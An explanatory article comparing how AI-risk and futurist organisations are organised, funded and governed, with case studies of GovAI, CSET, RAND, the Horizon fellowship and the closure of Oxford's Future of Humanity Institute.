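# How futurist and AI-risk organisations are structured: think tanks, university centres, advocacy groups and consultancies compared

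## What kinds of organisation are these, and how do they differ?

An AI-risk organisation exists mainly to study or reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including threats to humanity's survival. Most are private, small and recent. They grew up alongside older groups concerned with the long-term future as a whole: transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to exceed current human biological limits; academics who study existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential; and professional forecasters, who sell their judgement to clients. These groups share ideas and staff, and newspapers tend to describe them all as "experts" or "a think tank", but they have much less in common legally and financially.

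Strictly speaking, a think tank produces policy research and advice for governments and the press without being part of government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a donor-funded think tank. In 2025 it took in its largest cohort of year-long visitors, relaunched a course on US AI policy and tried out a new London office for co-working and events. A university research centre is part of a university, which employs its staff. The best-known example was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Transhumanist societies are older and more loosely organised. Humanity+, which began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, is a membership body, like a learned society or a hobby club.

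Campaign groups try to get a particular decision from governments. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants them to pause AI development, and it organises protests and meetings with officials. Consultancies such as Good Judgment Inc sell forecasts and forecasting training to companies and public agencies. Research charities such as Redwood Research run experiments on AI systems. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood investigated OpenAI's AI agents after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that it is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI-risk work. Governments also have AI safety institutes, but unlike these private organisations, they are part of the state.

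### Four questions

These organisations differ in who owns or hosts them, who pays for them, what they produce, and who can stop them. Their names are a poor guide, since any group may call itself an institute.

Under charity law, these organisations often have no owner. A restricted grant must be spent on the purpose the funder names, while an unrestricted grant leaves the choice to the recipient, so two groups with the same donor and the same income can have quite different freedom. A consultancy's client, unlike a donor, expects a product in return and may want to keep it private. A think tank may have more effect through its former members than through its reports. Former members of GovAI's programmes, for example, have gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

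Outsiders rarely ask who can stop an organisation's work. A funder can decline to renew a grant, a board can dismiss a director, and a university can refuse to hire staff for a centre. An AI company can withhold access to a model that a research charity wants to test. Because different people often hold these powers, a centre that still has money may have to close.

In the typical case the forms compare as follows.

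| Form | Who owns or hosts it | Who pays | What it produces | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded think tank | No owner; a board controls it | Foundations and wealthy individuals | Reports, briefings, fellowships | The board; a main donor |
| University research centre | The university | Grants and gifts, usually through the university | Papers, books, teaching, some policy advice | The university; funders |
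| Transhumanist society | No owner; members or a board control it | Dues, small gifts, conference fees | Meetings, magazines, declarations | Members or the board; volunteers who drift away |
| Campaign group | No owner; a board controls it | Donors, sometimes members | Lobbying, protests, advertising | The board; donors |
| Forecasting consultancy | Founders or shareholders | Clients | Forecasts, workshops, training | The owners; clients who leave |
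| Research charity | No owner; a board controls it | Grants, sometimes fees from AI companies | Experiments, tests of AI models | The board; funders; companies that refuse access |

### The legal forms

"Nonprofit" and "tax-exempt" have different meanings in the US, though Americans use them interchangeably. According to the IRS, the US federal tax authority, "nonprofit" refers to how an organisation is incorporated under state law, while tax exemption is a status the IRS grants to organisations that qualify. The state-law form determines ownership. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the research arm of the US Congress, a nonprofit generally may not distribute its assets to the people who control it and must use them for its purpose. The founder of a nonprofit institute can run it for decades and draw a salary, but cannot sell it and keep the proceeds.

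Most US think tanks and research charities have 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. Under the IRS's *Exemption Requirements*, such an organisation must exist and operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as education or science, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. It may not make influencing legislation a substantial part of its work or take any part in campaigns for or against political candidates. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction.

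The two forms also differ in what the government learns about donors. Under current rules, the IRS generally requires only 501(c)(3) bodies and political organisations to report their contributors' names and addresses on their annual returns; other exempt organisations need only keep those records themselves. Even when the IRS receives the names, the public generally does not see them (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Outsiders therefore rely largely on what a group and its funders choose to publish. A contractor who surveyed the field in 2026 wondered where The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which had nine staff and had launched a six-figure advertising campaign the year before, got its money (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, 2026).

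A public benefit corporation is a company whose shareholders may take profits, but its charter also commits it to a public purpose, which its directors must weigh against the shareholders' interests. Elicit, which makes AI research tools, is one. It came out of a charity, Ought, which sold Elicit intellectual property and transferred most of its staff there in September 2023.

The rules are slightly different in England and Wales, where a charity may have only purposes that the law recognises as charitable and must serve the public benefit. Its trustees, who are usually unpaid, govern it under the supervision of the Charity Commission. It may campaign for a change in the law that would further its purposes, but it may not have a political purpose or support a political party.

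A new group can delay choosing one of these forms by using a fiscal sponsor. This is an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project that is not a legal entity, usually for a percentage of the income. The project can start work within weeks, and its donors still get their tax deduction. But its leaders do not control the bank account, and the sponsor is legally responsible for their spending. Even if the project has its own name, website and director, its position is closer to a university centre's than to an independent institute's.

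### Does the form shape the work?

The law determines what these bodies may do with their money. Scholars of think tanks differ considerably on whether a body's legal status also indicates anything about the research it publishes.

The sociologist Thomas Medvetz (2012), in *Murky Power*, treats American think tanks as "boundary organizations", meaning formal organisations that are distinctive and effective because they sit between more established institutions. A think tank combines resources from academia, politics, business and the media that are seldom found together. It can then make products that none of those institutions makes and claim the role of intermediary between them. Because it follows the rules of several fields at once, it may at first seem internally divided.

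In his interviews, policy experts describe their day-to-day work as a mix of four roles. As scholars, they want rigour and the respect of academics. As something like political aides, they need to know which committee is about to vote, because even a fine study is no use to anyone in the process if it arrives two years after the vote. They are also salespeople, with donors, legislators and journalists as customers, and media specialists, who must fit an argument into a newspaper column or a few seconds of television. These roles bring in credibility, access, money and attention, all of which the organisation needs, so dropping any one of them would hurt it.

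Of the four things a think tank pursues, access, money and attention reinforce one another: an expert who advises senators is more likely to appear on television, and donors notice. Scholarship requires time, distance from patrons and some indifference to publicity, so think tanks are pushed towards timely, quotable work instead. They still cannot give up scholarship, because it separates them from lobbying firms, which usually have more money and better access. Medvetz's account therefore suggests that think tanks will produce work that is academic in form but timed to political events.

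AI-risk organisations fit this picture, but their relationship with business is more complicated. For most think tanks, business is mainly a source of money. AI companies are also the subject of AI-risk research, the owners of the systems researchers want to examine, and a likely next employer. Business may therefore have more influence on these organisations than on the older American institutes Medvetz based his account on.

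Diane Stone (2007), in *Recycling Bins, Garbage Cans or Think Tanks*, had already argued that think tanks were losing their distinctiveness and that "legal-organisational form no longer follows function". She criticised the familiar image of the think tank as a "bridge" between research and power, which assumes that the two are separate and that a special kind of organisation connects them. She found that many other kinds of organisation were doing the same work. Campaigning bodies such as Greenpeace and Oxfam had built research centres whose policy analysis was not very different from that of the Brookings Institution, one of the oldest American think tanks. Accounting and consulting firms had set up divisions to advise governments on reform, and university institutes were giving policy briefings and taking on consultancy. The label had also spread to research units inside government in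 China, party foundations in Germany and corporate institutes in Japan, so independence could no longer define a think tank.

Cases that support her are easy to find in the AI field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley spent two decades on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe, then turned mainly to public advocacy in 2024 while remaining the same charity. People also move between types of organisation. The mentors in *apply to mats summer 2026*, a call for applicants to the MATS research fellowship, come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI and Redwood Research. If companies, a state body, a think tank and a charity all train the same newcomers, their research probably doesn't differ much in kind.

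Stone's evidence has limits, however. She relied mainly on taking part in think tank networks and events, supplemented by surveys and the institutes' websites, and she did not compare research by different kinds of organisation on the same question. Oxfam and Brookings both publish policy analysis, but they may reach their conclusions in different ways. She also does not claim that all dependence is harmless. She says that institutes with international sponsors tend to have research agendas close to their funders' policy interests, but also that institutes with party or corporate ties can produce good technical work. If her argument is right, an organisation's form is a weaker clue than it might seem, and its money and personal connections are stronger ones. Medvetz's evidence has a different weakness, because people's descriptions of their own role show what demands they think they must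 satisfy, and not necessarily what ends up in their reports.

Medvetz and Stone both reject the idea of a think tank as a neutral messenger, but they interpret its blurred boundaries differently. Medvetz sees them as the source of the think tank's power, and so as a reason to treat it as a distinct kind of organisation, while Stone sees them as a sign that the category is dissolving. In principle, one could test this by comparing a think tank and a university centre that had the same funder and similar staff and worked on the same problem. If Medvetz is right, their output should still diverge over time, because only the think tank has to please legislators and journalists to survive. If Stone is right, their output should look much alike, and a change of funder would matter more than a change of organisational form. Nobody has run that comparison on AI-risk organisations, so the evidence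 has to come from the histories of particular ones.

### How many people work in the field

The most detailed public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), gives about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical AI-safety work and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier, McAleese had put the figures at 300 and 100. The count covers 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21% a year and non-technical staff numbers by about 30%. A newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), offers a looser estimate of the same order, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

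McAleese listed every organisation he could find, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn entries and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, while the table lists 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on the relevant questions. Others pointed out that the list omitted Chinese research groups and academics who work on safety without using the word.

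One commenter tried to estimate how many people McAleese's count misses. In 2022 McAleese believed that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but in 2025 he put the 2016 figure above 100. The commenter reasoned that if each new count adds people whom earlier ones missed, the true number is probably 50 to 100% above the present count, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his model. The old model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, while the new one uses today's headcount for every year since the organisation's founding, which inflates the early years. Part of the upward revision therefore comes from the new model and is little help in estimating how many people the present count misses.

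A rough check still suggests that McAleese's total is too low. MATS, a training programme, has had 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That is around 350 people, or nearly a third of McAleese's whole field. Some will have started their jobs after his count, but this is still a large share for one programme.

Besides private AI-risk organisations, the total includes 110 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and 135 at British, American and European Union government bodies. Together these make up more than a fifth of the total. McAleese sorts the non-technical groups by activity, not legal form, and his categories show the problem Stone described. He lists the AI Futures Project, best known for a detailed forecast of how AI might develop, under advocacy, but Epoch AI, which also studies where AI is heading,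 under forecasting. Epoch AI has 5 FTEs in the technical table and another 20 in the non-technical one.

MATS commissioned a newer census in spring 2026, paying a contractor to spend several weeks finding every organisation that works on AI safety and estimating its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* explains why such counts go wrong but omits the totals, which the contractor expected MATS to publish in a formal report later that year.

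Some people appear at more than one organisation, including one man who was named in a senior position at four. The reason was innocent, as he regularly funded safety groups, and funders often take leadership or advisory roles in the groups they support. Contractors, by contrast, tend not to appear at all, as one contractor writes of himself in the notes.

Organisations that work on AI alongside other subjects are harder to classify. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, but many of the projects it supports concern risks other than AI. Non-Trivial, a scholarship programme for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as biosecurity and global health. It would be wrong to leave the programme out of the AI-safety field altogether, though counting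 a fifth of it is also odd.

The contractor found a great many websites that someone had evidently put up in a burst of enthusiasm, with a statement of the problem, a call to action and a contact address, and then never updated. From outside, such a site can be hard to tell from a small group that works quietly. Large groups can be overlooked too. McAleese's published table omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy body with 34 employees. It lists the China AI Safety and Development Association with 10 full-time-equivalent staff, but the contractor describes the association as a network of existing Chinese institutions that functions despite having no staff and almost no budget.

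## How does a donor-funded policy think tank work?

A donor-funded policy think tank does not charge for its research or for the advice it gives officials, so it has no sales figures to indicate whether the advice was any good. It has to find other ways to persuade donors that it achieves something.

GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019, both study AI policy. Both have received most of their money from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Helen Toner runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board. GovAI left its university in 2021, while CSET is still part of Georgetown.

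### From a grant to a government job

CSET began with a $55 million grant to Georgetown that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. Muehlhauser (2019) defended it as "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail in the hope that a few will succeed on a large scale. He acknowledged that it is hard to give useful advice about effects of AI that are still speculative and poorly understood. At this stage, success for the think tank means getting its grant renewed. Renewal shows that the funder, who may know the work well, is satisfied, but it is hardly an independent test. The funder and the think tank can even produce the public record of a grant together. CSET staff, for example, reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of a later grant before it went online.

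General-support grants formally leave the choice of research questions to the think tank. Under its *Funding Policy*, CSET draws its agenda partly from questions that policymakers send in and partly from its staff's own ideas. In practice, experts also consider what funders want. Medvetz, in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, describes how many of them dropped earlier topics after the attacks of September 2001 and proposed "terrorism studies" instead. Government priorities also influence the choice. GovAI's researchers spent part of 2025 on whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the US (they found total costs about equal), and they planned to help inform the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2026. Think tanks have almost no way to measure whether they chose well. GovAI reports growing requests for its advice but gives no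 figure, and officials may simply be asking experts they already know.

The usual product is a report. In December 2025, GovAI's Luca Righetti published one on how to use historical cases, expert judgement and base rates to turn tests of an AI model's biological knowledge into an estimate of risk. He considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain.

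That kind of review is more informative than the number of publications, which think tanks usually advertise. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 papers and reports and eight shorter pieces. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a similar body, counts more than 30 publications. These totals count a two-page comment the same as a year's research. GovAI's list also includes a paper with 44 authors, only a few of them from GovAI.

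Much of the advice reaches officials in private. In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group brought 10 to 15 experts together to discuss Britain's position between the US and China. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. GovAI also writes tailored analysis for governments and companies. Officials speak more freely in such settings, but outsiders cannot check what advice they received. CSET reported 200 briefings in 2024, which could include briefings for both cabinet secretaries and junior aides.

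Testimony is easier to verify, because legislatures publish it. CSET's William Hannas testified to a Senate committee in July 2025 about Chinese technology transfer. Toner appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, according to CSET's staff page *Helen Toner*. But an invitation to testify is weak evidence of influence, because committees choose their witnesses and often know what they will say.

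One CSET project shows how the steps fit together. Its analysts examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to find out which companies were supplying the Chinese military. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the findings as an exclusive. CSET then held a conference on them, with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, as the main speaker. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the work also informed congressional oversight of chip exports. This is better evidence of influence than most projects offer, because the data were new and the audience is documented. But Moolenaar already wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, so CSET may have given him evidence for his position without changing it.

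Finally, people leave for government. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, but the figure has no comparison group. Selection could explain much of it, since GovAI had 18,000 applications in 2025 for 81 fellowships (its director's introduction to the same report gives 74) and the people it admitted would probably have had good careers anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

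The growth in applications, from 9,700 the year before, is also hard to interpret, because GovAI ran three rounds instead of two and opened a programme in Washington. LawAI's applications rose from 638 to 6,089 over the same period, which suggests interest in the whole field was rising. These numbers measure demand for the training, not whether the officials who have had it make better decisions.

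### GovAI after Oxford

GovAI grew out of a research group that Allan Dafoe started at Yale in 2016 and an Oxford programme that followed in 2017. It became a centre within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior post. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's standing in the university depended on his appointment. GovAI chose to leave, partly for this reason and partly because it expected less administration outside the university and most of its members already worked elsewhere.

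Leaving solved the problem with Oxford but created another, because Dafoe would now help lead a group that studied the regulation of AI companies while he worked for one. A commenter on the announcement called this a severe conflict of interest and asked how it would affect research on state control of such companies. A GovAI staff member replied that the group's policy work had seldom praised particular companies or judged whether there should be more regulation, and that people with a clear conflict would stand aside. This was only partly reassuring, because although a group that avoids judging companies has fewer conflicts, judging them is one of the more useful things an independent group can do.

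After leaving Oxford, GovAI operated for about three years under a fiscal sponsor, the effective altruism charity later known as Effective Ventures, whose trustees had final authority over it. GovAI counts 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation.

GovAI's own board has moved further from both industry and funders. The five advisers at the 2021 relaunch included Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy. By November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed four directors, none of them as an employee of an AI company or a foundation. They were two academics, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Toner. McCauley and Toner had, however, both sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

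GovAI's finances have changed less. Open Philanthropy made it two grants in February 2025, $3.0 million for general support and $0.4 million for building up the field, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million. These three grants equal just over half of GovAI's spending that year, though they may cover more than one year, and the total excludes a further grant made in May.

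### CSET inside Georgetown

CSET is part of Georgetown's school of foreign service and receives its grants through the university. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, when CSET's director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy made a larger grant that August, which it lists as $38.9 million over three years and CSET announced as $42 million. By either figure, CSET's total for 2019 to 2025 was more than $100 million, or roughly $14 million to $17 million a year. The Hewlett Foundation, a university network and Georgetown also contributed.

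Few new think tanks have had such secure funding. CSET could hire more than 50 full-time staff, including people who could read Chinese or build large datasets, without first proving that anyone would pay for their work. But the funding commitment ran only to 2025, and by late 2024 CSET was asking readers for donations.

| | GovAI | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent 501(c)(3) with a UK subsidiary | Part of Georgetown University |
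| Money | Spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double 2024 | Over $100 million in total for 2019–2025 |
| Main funders | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving, with smaller sums from the Hewlett Foundation and others |
| Board | Four directors in November 2026 | No separate governing board; an advisory board, launched in 2025 with six members |
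| Staff | 40 full-time at the end of 2025; about 60 people listed in November 2026 | More than 50 full-time at the time of the 2021 grant |
| Recent output | 36 publications and shorter pieces in 2025; 81 fellows | 93 publications, 20 events and 200 briefings in 2024 |

Leaving Oxford gave GovAI its own board, employment rules and London office, which it has used to grow quickly. It also had to pay for things a university would normally provide. About a fifth of its 2025 spending went on premises and equipment, including fitting out that office, and it has hired its own general counsel and a personnel team. CSET can leave much of this to Georgetown, and its reports carry the university's name. In return, Georgetown has the authority over CSET that GovAI's board has over GovAI. When CSET changed directors in September 2025, the dean of the school of foreign service spoke for Toner's appointment.

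Losing Coefficient Giving would be more serious than losing any other supporter, both for the think tank with a host and for the one without.

GovAI publishes a great deal on how AI companies should manage risk, while CSET concentrates on China, military technology and the workforce. CSET's founders set out to study national security from the start, so legal form doesn't explain the difference.

### Rules on recusal and company money

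GovAI published its rules on conflicts of interest while it still had a fiscal sponsor. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also not offer opinions or anything else that could bias it. At the time, GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations, and it promised to refuse any gift it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

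It is unclear whether these rules still apply. The published text still lists Effective Ventures as in charge and Dafoe as chair of the advisers, and neither has been true for some time. GovAI's current description of itself contains no rule on recusal or company money. The funders it names for 2025 are foundations and individual donors, which is consistent with the old ban on company money. But that ban applied only "currently", so it was never a permanent commitment, and GovAI has rewritten most of its website and could easily restate it.

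A ban on company donations does not cover gifts from people who became rich from AI companies, or unpaid advice from company employees. Four of GovAI's 26 listed affiliates work at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, and another runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI. GovAI's researchers also give AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company would consider unacceptable and how it would avoid them. Even so, in 2025 they published a critical analysis of one practice in such frameworks, relaxing safeguards when a competitor releases a riskier model. But researchers who will need a company's cooperation in future have a reason to be polite about it, even if it gives them no money.

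Other think tanks have different rules on funding. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes no money from for-profit organisations. CSET accepts foundations, individuals and "other funding sources", provided they respect its intellectual independence. The Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, takes corporate money but treats its main corporate funding as general support that the donor cannot tie to a project (Partnership on AI, *Transparency and Governance*). This rule protects individual projects from a donor's wishes, but the organisation may still hesitate to offend a company whose funding it expects every year.

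### RAND and the government contract

RAND follows an older model. It began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces at the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. A government agency typically agrees a question with RAND, pays for the study and receives the results. Because the agency is both reader and customer, it can stop buying work it finds useless. CSET and GovAI lack this check. The drawback is that agencies rarely commission research on questions they would rather avoid. More than half of RAND's funding comes from the US federal government, according to *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile account of the AI-safety field by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship.

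RAND received philanthropic money for AI work after Matheny, CSET's first director, became its president in 2022. The following year Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. This was a small part of RAND's income of several hundred million dollars a year, but a large sum for research that few agencies were then funding.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the government. Critics objected that a foundation with ties to leading AI companies was paying for advice on how to regulate those companies, and that its interest in catastrophic risk was drawing attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. RAND defended its part as the sort of expert help that governments regularly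 request from it. Officials may have wanted the help, and a donor's money may still have determined which experts were available to give it.

The Foundation for Freedom Online objects for almost the opposite reason. It worries more about experts with government ties gaining power over private companies than about private donors steering the government. It compares AI-safety researchers to the specialists in online disinformation whom it accuses of censorship, and cites RAND's collaboration with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. That collaboration is poor evidence that either organisation has distorted a finding.

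### Paying for staff in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit set up in 2022 by former CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot, pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields to work full time for up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Think tanks, by contrast, usually have to wait for their former fellows to find government jobs. Horizon selects and trains its fellows and helps match them with a host office, which doesn't pay for them. Fellows receive $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, with help towards health care and moving costs, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

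Congress has long accepted help of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among many outside programmes, including one run by the Geological Society of America and one for veterans. The geological society may well have views on mining law, but few people consider its fellowship scandalous.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows, paid largely with Open Philanthropy's money, were working in congressional offices and federal agencies that dealt with AI. Critics pointed to the funder's personal and financial links with OpenAI and Anthropic. They feared that the fellows would favour licensing rules that only large companies could afford, and would draw attention away from AI's present harms. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon ran the programme itself and that fellows took instructions from their host offices.

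The reply addresses the idea that a donor was giving orders. It is less convincing on selection, because whoever chooses and trains the fellows can influence the advice an office hears without giving any instructions. Testing this would require comparing the bills and amendments of offices that had a Horizon fellow with those of similar offices that did not. No such study seems to exist. Supporters instead cite retention. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation for donors, states that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. High retention gives critics who think the fellows have too much influence more reason for concern.

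The scheme continued despite the criticism. Horizon reported more than 85 fellows and alumni in 2025 and more than 100 in the summer of 2026, when it was recruiting for 2027. Congress still has little expertise of its own. Irwin (2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, found that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, with a fellow his own office would recruit.

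## How does a university research centre work, and why did the Future of Humanity Institute close?

Most university research centres can't sign a lease, hire a lawyer or change banks, as GovAI can, because the university holds their funds and answers for them in court, even when the director has raised all the money. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had its own name, logo and website, but it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In its last years it had more money than it managed to spend, yet it closed in 2024 after the faculty decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts.

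### What a university gives and what it controls

A new centre probably gains most from the university's name. Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and an obvious home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Being part of Oxford made people more willing to listen to its work on subjects such as human extinction.

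A university centre can also work with the university's students. In 2018 FHI began offering scholarships to Oxford doctoral students from subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. An independent think tank can fund doctoral students but cannot award their degrees. A university can also give researchers academic titles, a library, a pension and help with visas, and its insurance and charitable status cover the centre from the first day.

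In return, the university decides whom the centre may employ and on what terms. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work that outsiders could judge. FHI found it almost impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, though by the end most of its researchers were not philosophers.

Dismissing people was also close to impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and let them run out for people who were unsuitable. Sandberg guesses that "maybe about 30%" of the people it employed were offered an extension. He thinks the short contracts selected for people who loved the work over careerists. They must also have put off some good researchers who had children or a permanent job elsewhere. They left FHI vulnerable too, because a university can shrink a centre staffed this way just by stopping hiring.

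Spending goes through the university too. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators counted 308 emails that they had to read and write before the money reached the institute's account. The office jokingly adopted "the Oxford" as a unit of administrative work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI's Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a forecasting project to the whole world. A philanthropist offered the money, but the university's procedures made it too hard to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. The journalist Tom Ough tells the story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the fullest outside account of the institute.

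### How much of a grant reaches the work

Universities also charge for their services. They divide research costs into direct costs, such as a researcher's salary or travel, and indirect costs, or overhead, such as shared buildings, libraries, payroll and legal compliance. They usually state overhead as a percentage of the direct costs, not of the whole grant, so the amount left for direct costs is the grant divided by one plus the overhead rate.

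Suppose a centre wins a $1,000,000 grant and its university charges overhead at 55% of the amount spent on the work, a rate like those that large American research universities negotiate with the federal government. The centre has about $645,000 for the work ($1,000,000 divided by 1.55), and the university receives the other $355,000. That is a little over a third of the grant, though people often take "55% overhead" to mean that the university gets more than half.

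Many foundations pay much less towards indirect costs. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect funding to 10% of direct costs, and its guidance for grantees describes the limit as non-negotiable. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that also makes grants, sets the same rate in its *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023). According to a list Carnegie Mellon University keeps for its staff, the rate is 20% for the Ford Foundation, 10% for Gates Foundation grants to American universities, and zero for some smaller foundations.

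| Overhead added to direct costs | Reaches the work | Goes to the university |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (illustrative federal rate) | $645,000 | $355,000 |
| 20% (Ford) | $833,000 | $167,000 |
| 10% (Coefficient Giving, GiveWell, Gates) | $909,000 | $91,000 |
| 0% (some smaller foundations) | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the centre passes part of a grant on to partners, Coefficient Giving does not let the main recipient charge overhead on that part, while GiveWell allows it on the first $25,000 of each transfer. Independent organisations get slightly better terms than universities. Coefficient Giving typically lets them charge up to 15%, which would leave about $870,000 of the same grant for the work.

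A cap on overheads leaves more of a grant for research, but it does not reduce the university's cost of hosting the centre. If that cost is above 10%, the university must find the rest elsewhere or provide less support. A £13.3 million grant with a 10% cap, for instance, would give the university only about £1.2 million towards several years of administration. A centre that relies on capped grants can therefore seem well funded to its own staff but a drain to the administrators who process its contracts.

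### From three years to nineteen

FHI began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association seven years earlier, persuaded the university to spend a small part of it on what he called big-picture questions. This covered Bostrom and three salaried researchers for three years.

At first FHI studied what funders would pay for. The European Union funded its first large project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the small group produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters. Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done mainly to fulfil grants. Later the insurer Amlin paid FHI to study whether it was dangerous for the whole insurance industry to rely on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg writes that the work was useful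 but "not a natural fit".

Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Oxford Martin School, which administered Martin's gift, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists for these sources total a little over £4 million and roughly match these percentages. FHI's early income was more varied than the percentages show, because they leave out two awards that he reports separately: $1.8 million to FHI researchers from the Future of Life Institute, an American AI-risk charity, in 2015, and €2 million from the European Research Council.

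FHI's funding grew after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The two grants came to more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had provided in its first eleven years. FHI could now choose its own subjects. It set up a biosecurity team and a two-year programme for young researchers, and shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

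The 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, but FHI left a large part of it unspent. According to Sandberg, this was because the faculty had too few administrators to process the hiring and later stopped it altogether. FHI was short of money in its early years, and Sandberg's main advice to successors is still to seek long-term funding with few conditions. FHI eventually had such funding but could make only limited use of it without permission to hire.

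The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. The university sometimes agreed to lift it after negotiations, but never for long. GovAI, by then the institute's largest team, left in 2021. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 staff numbers, and that year it lost the ability to update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

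With contracts this short, a complete freeze could have emptied the institute in about three years, roughly the time between the freeze and the faculty's announcement. The freeze did not cause all of the decline, since GovAI's departure would have reduced the headcount anyway.

### Whose fault was it?

According to the closing notice on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute closed because of "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg says more bluntly that bureaucracy gradually suffocated it. He is an interested party and says his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

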